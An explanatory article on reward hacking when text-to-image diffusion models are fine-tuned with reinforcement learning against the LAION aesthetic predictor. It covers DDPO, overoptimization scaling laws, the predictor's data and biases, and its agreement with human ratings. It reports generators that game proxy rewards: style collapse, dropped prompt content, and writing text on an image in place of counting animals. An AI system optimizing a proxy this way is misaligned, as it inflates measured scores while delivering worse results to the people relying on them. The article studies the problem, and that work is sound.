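# Hacking of aesthetic score predictors in diffusion reinforcement learning

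## What does it mean to hack an aesthetic score?

An aesthetic predictor is a model that takes an image and returns a number estimating how much people would like it. A well-known one from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open image datasets, rates pictures on a nominal scale of 1 to 10. People first used such predictors to sort pictures, for instance to pick the better-looking ones out of a large web collection. Since 2023 researchers have also trained image generators to raise the score. If training runs long enough, the score keeps rising while the pictures drift toward a single style, come to resemble one another and leave out parts of the prompt, which researchers call reward hacking.

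### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, makes a picture by removing noise. Its training starts from the opposite end. The training program takes a real image x₀ with its caption c, mixes in random noise ε at a randomly chosen level t, and has a neural network guess the noise. The loss, in the notation of Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, is the squared error of that guess:

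‖ε − ε_θ(α_t x₀ + σ_t ε, c, t)‖²

Here α_t sets how much of the image remains, σ_t sets how much noise goes in, and θ stands for the network's weights.

The sampler starts each new picture from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, the sampler removes a little, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. This repeats about 50 times. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the final result into pixels. The main experiments of 2023 used 50 steps. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, still used 50 for the final images of FLUX.2, a generator with 32 billion parameters, but only 10 per image during training. A number called the random seed fixes the starting noise, so different seeds normally give different pictures for the same prompt.

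The prompt enters at every step, as an input to the network. Most systems then amplify its effect with a trick called classifier-free guidance. The network makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler combines them as

w · ε(with prompt) + (1 − w) · ε(without prompt).

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) set w to 5 in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. The result is five times the prompted estimate minus four times the unprompted one, which exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes.

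The diffusion training loss measures how well the network predicts the noise in training images, regardless of how good the images look. Minimizing it approximates maximum likelihood training, in which the model learns to assign high probability to images like those in its data. Black and colleagues note that likelihood is a poor proxy for visual quality, since changes that make training follow likelihood more strictly often make the images look worse. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, similarly attribute wrong object counts and colours to the model optimizing likelihood rather than faithfulness to the prompt.

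### Fine-tuning on a reward

Reward fine-tuning tries to supply the missing aim after the main training is over. It needs a base model (the pretrained generator) and a reward, meaning any procedure that turns an image, and perhaps its prompt, into a number. Then it runs a loop:

1. Draw some prompts and generate images with the current model.
2. Score every image with the reward.
3. Change the model's weights so that it produces higher-scoring images.
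4. Go back to the first step with the changed model.

The loop adjusts the weights to maximize the average of r(x₀, c), the reward of a finished image x₀ for prompt c. Researchers usually measure the length of a run in reward queries, each of which scores one image. Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round in their main method, so a run of 50,000 queries took about 195 rounds, or roughly four hours on a cluster of Google's TPU chips. For the aesthetic score, they drew prompts from a list of 45 common animals.

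Algorithms differ mainly in how they update the model's weights. DDPO (Black et al.) treats each denoising step as an action and reinforces the steps that led to high reward. DRaFT (Clark et al.) backpropagates the reward's gradient through the sampling steps.

DRaFT also keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Where a layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix W₀, LoRA adds a second matrix BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. If the layer has 1,000 by 1,000 weights, and B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows (a "rank" of 8), LoRA trains 16,000 new numbers instead of a million. Because the addition stays separate, a user can later multiply it by one half, for example, to get a model partway between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

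The diffusion model trains on its own images, with no new human pictures or opinions, so the reward is the only information about which images are good. Over successive rounds, the images also become less like those the reward model was trained on.

### The score and what it stands for

The aesthetic score is a proxy for how people would judge the images if asked. The score is related to human judgment because the LAION predictor's maker fitted it to three sets of human ratings, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). But the predictor doesn't receive the prompt. Its only input is a CLIP embedding, the list of numbers the CLIP model uses to represent an image.

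Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that degrades performance on the true objective. The term can usefully include the milder case in which the reward rises but performance on the true objective doesn't improve. Black and colleagues give an example from a different reward. They asked for a given number of animals and used a vision-language model (one that takes in images and answers in text) to supply the feedback. The generator learned to write on the picture instead of learning to count, and one image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

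Overoptimization is the stage of training when the reward keeps rising but the intended quality falls. The invented figures below describe a run that trains a generator on the aesthetic score, while a panel of people rates a sample of pictures from each checkpoint on the same 1-to-10 scale.

| Reward queries | Aesthetic score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
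| 20,000 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 30,000 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 40,000 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| 50,000 | 8.4 | 4.3 |

Training works roughly as intended up to 20,000 queries. Between 10,000 and 20,000, the score rises by 0.5 and the rating by only 0.3, so part of the score gain doesn't reflect better pictures, but people still like the pictures more than before. After 20,000 the run overoptimizes, and by 40,000 the panel prefers the base model. Someone who tracked only the score, in the middle column, would see steady progress and keep the last checkpoint, which is the worst one.

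The rise and fall is more than a teaching device. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. Human ratings cost too much to collect at every point of every run, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the people. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimized a language model against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and later fell. For reinforcement learning it fitted the curve

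R(d) = d · (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants for a given set-up and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the fine-tuned model's outputs with the starting model's. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. A proxy with a smaller b therefore allows training to go further before it does harm.

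Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls instead of just flattening. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true quality plus such error, and quality were also normally distributed, then raising the proxy would always raise the true quality. The true gain would equal the proxy gain times Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)), so with equal variances, each extra point of proxy score would add half a point of quality. This could describe the second and third rows of the table, but not the rows below them, where the gold score declines. For a decline, either the errors must follow a less well-behaved distribution or the optimizer must be finding outputs that the proxy systematically overrates.

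More human data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the KL divergence a proxy can safely support grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train it, and their experiments with language models fit this prediction closely. Ten times the data would then add only about 2.3 to the permitted divergence. The result concerns pairwise choices and text, so it applies to image ratings only by analogy, at best. Ban and colleagues' results with images are consistent with it, though. Their reward model was trained on about 5 million human votes, and when they optimized FLUX.2 against it alone, the reward kept climbing while quality soon levelled off and then declined. The same happened with PickScore, a public reward model. Even the best checkpoints from these runs won only 42% to 52% of comparisons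 with the base model, depending on the reward and on which AI judge compared the pictures.

### A penalty for moving away

The commonest brake is the KL penalty, which charges the model for leaving the base model's distribution. The training then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(fine-tuned model ‖ base model),

and β sets the price. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, write out the ideal solution: each image's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Take two images that the base model produces equally often, with scores of 7.0 and 7.5. At β = 0.5 the higher-scoring image becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.05 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and the other image has in effect vanished. A high price leaves the model close to where it began, and a low price lets it collapse onto whatever scores highest.

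For diffusion models, the penalty can be as simple as the squared difference between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and original networks, which is how Clark and colleagues computed it. It may not help much, though. In the language-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted like stopping the training early and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the original model, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues give another reason for doubt, which is that the training signal comes only from images that the current model generates, so nothing in the training restores a kind of image once the model has stopped producing it.

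### Three symptoms, and how to measure them

Hacking of an aesthetic score tends to show in three ways. Images for unrelated prompts share the same style, palette and lighting. New seeds or new prompts yield nearly the same composition. Objects, settings or styles requested in the prompt are missing. *PAST* (2026), which proposes its own remedy, also lists structural distortion and loss of detail, and describes the problem as unresolved.

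These symptoms can occur separately. A model might render every animal as an oil painting in golden light but still vary the pose and background. Another might return the same accurate photograph of a wolf for every seed. Loss of variety can have causes other than a faulty score, so it needs particular care as evidence. Liu and colleagues call it diversity collapse and argue that the objective itself produces it. The formula above supports their argument, because with β near zero, even a perfect measure of beauty would drive the model toward the single most beautiful picture.

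Researchers commonly measure variety with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares two images by the internal responses of an image-recognition network. Despite the word "similarity" in the name, a higher value means the images differ more, so a low average across seeds signals collapse.

To measure prompt fidelity, many researchers use CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *CLIPScore* (2021) for judging image captions. CLIP turns both the image and the text into lists of numbers, and the metric is 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero. In principle it ranges from 0 to 2.5 (*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, 2025). According to *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the similarities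 for long prompts fall in a narrow band and fail to track partial mismatches. CLIPScore also shares a weakness with the LAION predictor, since both depend on CLIP's representation of the image.

Finding out whether people like the pictures takes a held-out judge, meaning a metric or a group of people that played no part in the training reward, and a metric alone cannot settle the question. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a panel of eight people who did not know which method had made which image. They gave the proposed method 51.4% of their preferences, against 29.4% and 19.2% for two rivals. This is decent evidence about which of the three fine-tuned models is best, but the options did not include the base model, so it cannot show that any of them improved on it. Ban and colleagues did compare against the base model, using blind votes by users of the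 public Arena leaderboard. A version of FLUX.2 trained on a combination of rewards scored 69 points higher than the base, which by the usual Elo formula means winning about 60 of every 100 direct comparisons.

Where people are too expensive, researchers often turn to preference reward models, both as judges and as rewards. Developers train these on choices between images made for the same prompt, adjusting the model until the chosen image tends to get the higher number. Three of them recur in this literature:

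- ImageReward builds on BLIP, a vision-language model, and combines image and text features to estimate preference. (Clark and colleagues describe it as a version of CLIP; Hong and colleagues give BLIP.)
- PickScore is a version of CLIP further trained on the choices of people who generated and compared pictures in a web app.
- HPSv2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) also starts from CLIP. Its paid or recruited annotators compared images from many different generators, under instructions to consider the match with the prompt.

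Unlike the LAION predictor, all three take the prompt as an input, so they may detect a missing object, but not reliably. Ban and colleagues found that votes between pairs of images carry little information about whether every requested item is present. Their generator, trained only on a reward based on these votes, increasingly added generic embellishment and sometimes left out what the prompt had asked for.

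## What does the LAION aesthetic predictor measure?

The LAION predictor does not take the prompt as input, and it is simpler than the preference reward models. Its output is a weighted sum of the numbers in an image's CLIP embedding, and the weights are fitted to ratings by photography hobbyists and AI-art enthusiasts. It gives its highest scores to representational pictures of landscapes, city streets and people. On ordinary generated images, its scores agree moderately with human ratings.

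### From version 1 to version 2

LAION needed the predictor to sort LAION-5B, its collection of links to more than five billion captioned images from the web. Buschek and Thorp calculate in *Models All The Way Down* that looking at each image for one second would take one person 781 years of full-time work.

*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) announced several small models that do the rating instead. They predict how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image" on a scale from 1 to 10. Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION, listed Romain Beaumont as a second contact in the announcement. But Schuhmann made the predictor alone, according to Jordan Taylor and colleagues, who reconstructed its history for their audit, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*.

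Version 1 was a linear model that multiplied each number in an image's CLIP embedding by a fixed weight and added up the results. Schuhmann fitted the weights to 5,000 ratings from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a set of AI-generated pictures scored by users of the chat platform Discord. LAION's page on version 1 gives 4,000 ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10. He liked the results enough to gather more data for version 2, using a larger SAC, a set of logos called LAION-Logos, and the Aesthetic Visual Analysis dataset (AVA), which holds photographs from an online competition site.

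Schuhmann also tried more flexible models: neural networks with different numbers of layers and different activation functions, which nonlinearly transform a layer's output so that the next layer can respond to combinations of features. Some networks with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, predicted the ratings slightly more accurately than a linear model. He still chose a linear model because, judging by eye, he thought it put the most appealing pictures at the top when he used it to rank LAION-5B.

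This was a defensible choice for a filter. A network can fit the raters' scores slightly better and still give high scores to a few strange pictures among billions, and someone looking at the top of the ranking would notice them. But the test covered only pictures already on the web, so it could not show how the predictor would score images from a generator trained to maximize its scores.

Schuhmann chose the mix of data in the same way, including each dataset once because that suited his taste best. In the video that Taylor and colleagues found, he invites others to experiment with newer CLIP models and larger datasets, and says he can no longer find some of his code. LAION had not released a successor to the predictor by January 2026.

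### Who supplied the ratings

The dataset sizes in Schuhmann's announcement differ from those that Taylor and colleagues counted.

| Dataset | Announced size | Images in the audit's count | Mean ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 250,000 | 255,530 | 210.1 | Members of a photo-competition site |
| SAC | 176,000 | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 15,000 | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

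For SAC, Schuhmann's figure is the number of ratings, and the audit's is the number of rated images. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* describes a collection of over 238,000 images and over 176,000 ratings, and 146,372 rated images with an average of 1.2 ratings each come to about 176,000 ratings. The gap for LAION-Logos is harder to explain, since 26,730 images with an average of 1.48 ratings each would make nearly 40,000 ratings, and the announced 15,000 matches neither count. The set may have grown after the announcement. It has almost no documentation, and Taylor and colleagues found it only through an unlisted video.

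AVA supplies about 60% of the training images. Computer-vision researchers scraped its photographs in 2012 from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where members enter pictures in themed contests and vote on each other's work. Buschek and Thorp looked at the site's leaderboard, where the top 50 reviewers had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most were middle-aged photography enthusiasts from small American cities.

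These voters judged how good a photograph was as an entry on a theme, such as skyscapes, which is a different question from Schuhmann's. Their votes therefore allow comparisons within a contest but not between contests. "AVA: A Large-Scale Database for Aesthetic Visual Analysis" found that entries on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to receive lower scores. A model trained on all the contests together could learn to give gloomy subjects lower scores, however well they were photographed.

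Averaging the votes also discards information about how much people disagreed. The AVA dataset records the full spread of votes for each photograph, and the photographs people disagreed about were often unconventional, for example in their photographic technique. The LAION predictor was trained only on the mean, so a picture that half the voters loved and half disliked can have the same score in its training data as one that everybody found acceptable.

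SAC came from a Discord bot that let volunteers generate pictures and rate them. *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, by JD-P, describes the data as material for models that steer AI images toward human preferences, so this use was planned from the start. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. According to SAC's documentation, the raters were mostly Western AI developers and enthusiasts whose feedback would lean toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

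The typical SAC image has only one rating, so individual labels are noisy. Fitting a linear model to more than 400,000 images averages out much of the random disagreement between raters, but it doesn't remove a preference that most of them share.

### One weighted sum

The released code for version 2 looks more complicated than a linear model. In *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, from the public image-quality library IQA-PyTorch, the predictor passes the picture through OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 to get an embedding of 768 numbers and scales that embedding to length 1. Five layers then turn the 768 numbers into 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and finally 1.

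Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a list of constants, called biases. The number of parameters in the five layers is

787,456 + 131,200 + 8,256 + 1,040 + 17 = 927,969,

which agrees with the 928,000 that the model page of ttj, in *sac-logos-ava1-l14-linearMSE*, lists for a copy of the weights.

Nearly all of these parameters are redundant. The code contains lines that would put a ReLU between layers, but the programmer disabled them. The only things left between the layers are dropout steps, which randomly set some values to zero during training and do nothing when the finished model scores a picture. With two layers and no activation, an embedding e becomes

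W₂(W₁e + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)e + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again one matrix and one bias. Repeating the step for all five layers gives

score = w · e + b,

where w is a list of 768 weights and b is a single number. So 769 numbers do the work of 927,969. The weights file for a sister model with the same design takes up 3.71 megabytes in the copy of Schuhmann's repository by camenduru, in *improved-aesthetic-predictor*. The equivalent weighted sum would need about 3 kilobytes. The same repository holds a version with ReLU, to which this shortcut does not apply.

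A small invented example shows how the score behaves. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with weights 2 and 1 and a bias of 5. An image at (0.6, 0.8) would score 1.2 + 0.8 + 5 = 7.0, and one at (0.8, −0.6) would score 1.6 − 0.6 + 5 = 6.0. Because every embedding has length 1, only its direction matters, and the formula becomes

score = b + ‖w‖ cos θ,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight list and θ is the angle between the embedding and w. The best possible image would lie exactly along w and score 5 + √5, or about 7.2. In the real predictor, too, one direction in CLIP's space is best, and this gives fine-tuning a single target to push every image toward, whatever the prompt.

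Two images at the same angle to w get the same score, however much they differ in other ways. Because the score is linear in the embedding, it also cannot make the value of one feature depend on another. If soft focus improves a portrait but spoils a product photograph, the score can reflect this only if CLIP's embedding encodes the combination. It may well do so to some extent, since CLIP is a deep network whose output is far from linear in the pixels.

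The scale is nominally 1 to 10, but the code does not restrict scores to that range. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, publishes an example script for DDPO that uses the same five layers as its reward. The script's scoring function accepts both images and prompts but does not use the prompts.

### What a score of 6 means

Schuhmann ran version 2 on the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B that have English captions and published subsets at several thresholds.

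| Score at or above | Images | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.026% |

The median web image scores about 4.5 out of 10. Raising the minimum score from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the images that passed at 5, and raising it to 6.5 removes 95% of those left. Only about one web image in 3,800 reaches 6.5. A half-point gain therefore increases an image's rarity much more near the top of the scale than near the middle.

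Version 1 spread its scores far more widely than version 2. According to LAION, it gave about 326 million English-captioned images, or 15% of them, a score of 6 or more, and about 55 million a score of 7 or more. A score of 6 from version 1 is therefore a poor guide to the score version 2 would give. The AVA data probably explain much of the change, because an average of 200 votes rarely comes near 1 or 10. Version 1 was trained only on SAC, where most pictures had a single rating, and one person's rating is often near those extremes.

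Schuhmann gave the data to the academic team behind Stable Diffusion, which trained the first version of the model on the subset scoring 5 and above. Hugging Face's DDPO script starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by default. Fine-tuning that model on the aesthetic score therefore further trains a generator that already learned from images selected using the same predictor.

### Which pictures score high

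Taylor and colleagues examined the scores of three collections: the 1.2 billion web images scoring 4.5 or above, 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art from the 1850s to the 1950s. They focused mainly on images scoring 6.5 or above, a common cut-off for "high quality" in computer-vision research.

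The WikiArt results show the pattern most clearly.

| Group | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.97 | 539 | 4,602 |
| Portraits | 5.90 | 693 | 14,112 |
| Landscapes | 5.87 | 505 | 13,358 |
| Illustrations | 5.36 | 11 | 1,902 |
| Abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0 | 4,968 |
| Édouard Cortès | 7.09 | 208 | 214 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 6.94 | 168 | 170 |
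| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 1 | 762 |
| Andy Warhol | 5.22 | 0 | 107 |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 0 | 479 |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images at 6.5 or above. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Cortès and Blanchard, two French painters of city scenes, did better than any famous painter in the table, and nearly all their paintings scored above 6.5. If most of their paintings count as cityscapes, they account for well over half of that genre's high scores and may explain much of its lead over portraits and landscapes.

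The museum's images scored much lower. Only 177 of them reached 6.5, and only two reached 7. The 177 include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige account for 55 of them. No image from the departments of African, ancient American and Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic, ancient West Asian, or Greek and Roman art reached 6.5.

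Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward Western and Japanese art, though they add that flat, figurative pictures may have an advantage over photographs of objects. Their data suggest that this advantage is large. The median score is 5.73 for European paintings but 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts, almost the same as the 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Much of the difference between departments could therefore come from the kind of thing pictured. Under either explanation, filtering a dataset by score removes the photographs of objects.

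For the web images, Taylor and colleagues compared how often certain words appear in the captions of images scoring 6.5 or above with how often they would appear by chance. Captions that mention women were over-represented, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 of the captions, "gay" in 102 and "lesbian" in 20. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were also more common than expected by chance, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were less common. These results are good evidence of which images pass the filter, but weaker evidence of why they pass. For instance, captions with the word "woman" may more often belong to professional portraits or fashion photographs, and the predictor could be responding to the photography.

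Shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts were the main sources of images scoring 4.5 or above. Among images scoring 6.5 or above, a larger share came from sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Flickr and 500px.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is better described as measuring photorealism, citing the photographs that dominate its training data. This seems broadly right but too narrow. Impressionist paintings in WikiArt have a median score of 5.89, slightly above the 5.87 for Realist ones, and Hokusai's prints also score highly though they don't look like photographs. The high-scoring images do share recognisable subjects, mostly scenery, streets and people. Taylor and colleagues examined 27 sampled images scoring 6.5 or more, and all showed nature, a city or people.

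### What happens when one thing changes

Comparing different pictures leaves the cause of a high score uncertain, because a Cortès street scene and a Warhol print differ in almost every respect. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) changed one property of a picture at a time and scored the result. The study covers the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.

The main experiment used 210 photographs of real faces. Xu made the skin lighter or darker in three steps each way and left all the other pixels unchanged, which gave seven versions of each face and 1,470 images in total. The LAION score was close to its highest for the untouched photograph and fell as the skin was made lighter or darker. Xu calls this a fidelity preference. However, the predictor scores each edited photograph without access to the original, so the score probably falls because the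 edits make the photograph look slightly less like other photographs.

Xu then tested whether the effect depended on skin. Changing the lightness of the skin lowered the score by 0.074 points over both directions. Applying the same change to everything except the skin lowered it by 0.060 points, and the difference between the two results is well within the margin of error. Rotating the colours of the whole picture lowered the score by 0.032 points, and blurring the picture lowered it by 0.436, about six times as much as the skin edit. Of the four models, only the LAION predictor gave lower scores for all four kinds of change. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred faces.

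Apart from blur, these effects are small. The medians for landscapes and abstract paintings in WikiArt differ by 0.93 points, more than twelve times the penalty for the skin edit. Subject and style evidently affect the score far more than moderate changes in colour or lightness. The blur result shows that the predictor responds to sharpness, but not that it detects the artifacts generators produce.

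On 54 faces generated by SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, however, darkening the skin raised the LAION score and lightening it lowered the score. When Xu picked the highest-scoring image out of every four, the chosen skin tones were about one level darker on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale. The same selection had no significant effect on the real faces. Xu concludes that the pattern on synthetic faces comes mainly from how SDXL renders different skin tones, and that audits using only synthetic images can mislead.

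That is a fair conclusion about whether the predictor favours a skin tone in photographs of real people. But the synthetic result may be more relevant to reward fine-tuning, where the predictor scores only generated images. A quirk in how a generator draws dark or light skin would affect the reward even if the predictor treated real photographs evenly. The sample is small and comes from one generator, so the direction of the effect might not carry over to other generators.

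### Agreement with human ratings

*VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how well the score tracks what people think of generated pictures, which none of the evidence above establishes. In its benchmark, generators must combine several reference pictures while following visual instructions such as layout boxes and arrows. People rated a random sample of 168 of the resulting images on visual quality and other criteria, and the paper compares these ratings with the LAION scores.

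| Compared with human ratings of visual quality | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor, version 1 | 0.415 | 0.380 |
| LAION predictor, version 2 | 0.497 | 0.435 |
| GPT-5 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Other human ratings | 0.57 | 0.60 |

A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and a Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. Version 2's Pearson correlation is fairly close to the level at which people agree with one another, but its Spearman correlation is well below that level.

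With only 168 images, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.60 for version 2's Pearson correlation, so the apparent improvement over version 1 could be partly luck. Disagreement among human raters also limits how high any predictor's correlation could go.

The LAION score agreed better with GPT-5's ratings of visual quality, at 0.680, than with people's ratings. GPT-5 may be a more consistent rater. But GPT-5 and the LAION predictor could also both give high scores to qualities that people don't prefer, which is a reason for caution when an AI judge confirms a gain in aesthetic score.

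A correlation of 0.5 is useful for sorting. Among images like these, a picture that scores one standard deviation above average would tend to get a human rating about half a standard deviation above average. People may well dislike a particular high-scoring picture, but they should prefer a batch of high scorers to a random batch.

The correlation may overstate how well the predictor works as a training reward, even before any optimization. The generators in the benchmark differ greatly in quality, with average visual-quality scores from GPT-5 and Gemini combined ranging from 4.68 to 8.90 out of 10. If the 168 images come from both good and bad generators, part of the correlation comes from telling the two apart, which is comparatively easy. At the start of a fine-tuning run, the predictor has to rank images from a single generator, often for very similar prompts. Those images differ less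 in quality, so the correlation with human ratings would probably be lower.

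## How does DDPO raise the score, and what do its images become?

DDPO generates a batch of pictures, scores them, and makes the denoising steps that produced the high-scoring ones more likely. When Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion this way on the aesthetic score, its natural-looking animals turned into artwork. Their first published results instead showed minimalist line drawings, because a numerical fault, which didn't show in the training curve, had corrupted the scorer.

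### Denoising as a series of decisions

A diffusion model has no usable formula for the probability of a finished picture, because the sampler could have reached the same picture along countless paths from the starting noise. Training therefore cannot simply raise the probability of every image that scored well. Reward-weighted regression, an earlier method, instead reuses the ordinary diffusion loss, treating generated images as training data and giving the high scorers more weight. In a blog post about the work, Black and colleagues object that the diffusion loss only approximates likelihood and that the weighting only approximately maximizes the reward.

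DDPO works with the individual denoising steps instead, because each step is a random draw from a distribution with a simple formula. Black and colleagues treat sampling as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state.

| Term | Meaning in DDPO |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy image x_t |
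| Action | The slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} |
| Policy | The distribution from which the sampler draws x_{t−1}, given x_t and c |
| Reward | r(x₀, c) after the last step, and zero before it |

The distribution at each step is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The sampler computes its centre μ_θ from the network's noise estimate and then adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by a fixed spread s_t:

x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, t, c) + s_t z

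The fresh noise produces slightly different steps, so DDPO can learn which ones lead to better scores. Some samplers, including the one Clark and colleagues used for DRaFT, add no noise after the start. With such a sampler, each state has only one possible action, so DDPO would have no alternatives to compare.

### From scores to weight updates

Training aims to raise J(θ), the average reward of the model's images. The policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

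∇J(θ) = average of [ r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ],

where the average runs over prompts and over images sampled from the current model, and the sum runs over the denoising steps.

The formula follows from two facts. First, the probability of a whole path from noise to picture is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. The starting noise drops out of the gradient because its distribution doesn't depend on the weights. Second, ∇p = p · ∇log p, so the gradient of an average reward is also an average, which the program can estimate from a batch of samples.

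The formula does not include the gradient of r. DDPO needs only the scorer's numerical output, so the reward can be any procedure that returns a number. Two of the four rewards that Black and colleagues tried were based on the image's JPEG file size, which was minimized in one case and maximized in the other.

For a Gaussian step, the logarithm is easy to write down:

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖² / (2s_t²) + constant

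Raising the probability of a sampled point moves the centre μ_θ toward that point. Suppose the image were a single number, drawn from a distribution with a centre of 0 and a spread of 1. One sample lands at 0.5 and gets a reward of +2. Another lands at −0.5 and gets −2. The push on the centre is the reward times the sample's signed distance from the centre, so it is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the first sample and (−2) × (−0.5) = 1 for the second. Both samples push the centre upward, although the program has no information about why higher numbers get higher rewards.

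DDPO learns from a noisy signal because every step in generating an image gets the same credit for the final score, including any that made the image worse. A round of 256 images, each made in 50 steps, has 12,800 steps in total but only 256 scores. Only averaging over many images separates the helpful steps from the rest, which is a large part of why DDPO needs tens of thousands of reward queries.

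### Using a batch more than once

The formula holds only for images sampled from the current model. After a single update the weights have changed, and the batch is out of date. The simpler version of DDPO, which uses the classic REINFORCE estimator, throws the batch away and generates a new one. The better version keeps it for further updates and corrects for the mismatch by importance sampling. It multiplies each step's contribution by the ratio

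ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c),

where p_old is the model that generated the images. A step that the current model would take 1.2 times as often as the old one counts 1.2 times as much.

The correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ a lot, so DDPO borrows a limit from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that developers also use to train language models. For each step it maximizes

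min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A ),

where A is the reward after normalization, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. With δ = 0.1, for example, a step with a positive A gains nothing more once it has become 10% more likely, and a step with a negative A gets no further push once it has become 10% less likely.

Clipping limits how far the model moves on one batch, but not over the whole run. Each round starts with a new batch and the current model becomes the old one, so the ratio starts again at 1. If a step's probability rose by 1% every round, the step would be about seven times as likely after 195 rounds, the length of a 50,000-query run. DDPO's objective also has no KL penalty, so nothing in it keeps the model near its starting point.

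### Comparing wolves with wolves

Some prompts produce higher-scoring images than others, whatever the model does. Suppose three pictures of wolves score 5.7, 5.9 and 6.1, and three of ants score 5.1, 5.3 and 5.5. The average of all six is 5.6. If training compared each picture with that average, it would reinforce the steps that produced even the worst wolf and discourage those that produced even the best ant.

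DDPO avoids this by normalizing the reward separately for each prompt:

A = (r − m_c) / d_c,

where m_c and d_c are the mean and standard deviation of recent scores for prompt c. The best wolf and the best ant now get equal credit. With 256 images spread over 45 animals, each animal gets fewer than six pictures per round, so the program keeps running statistics across rounds.

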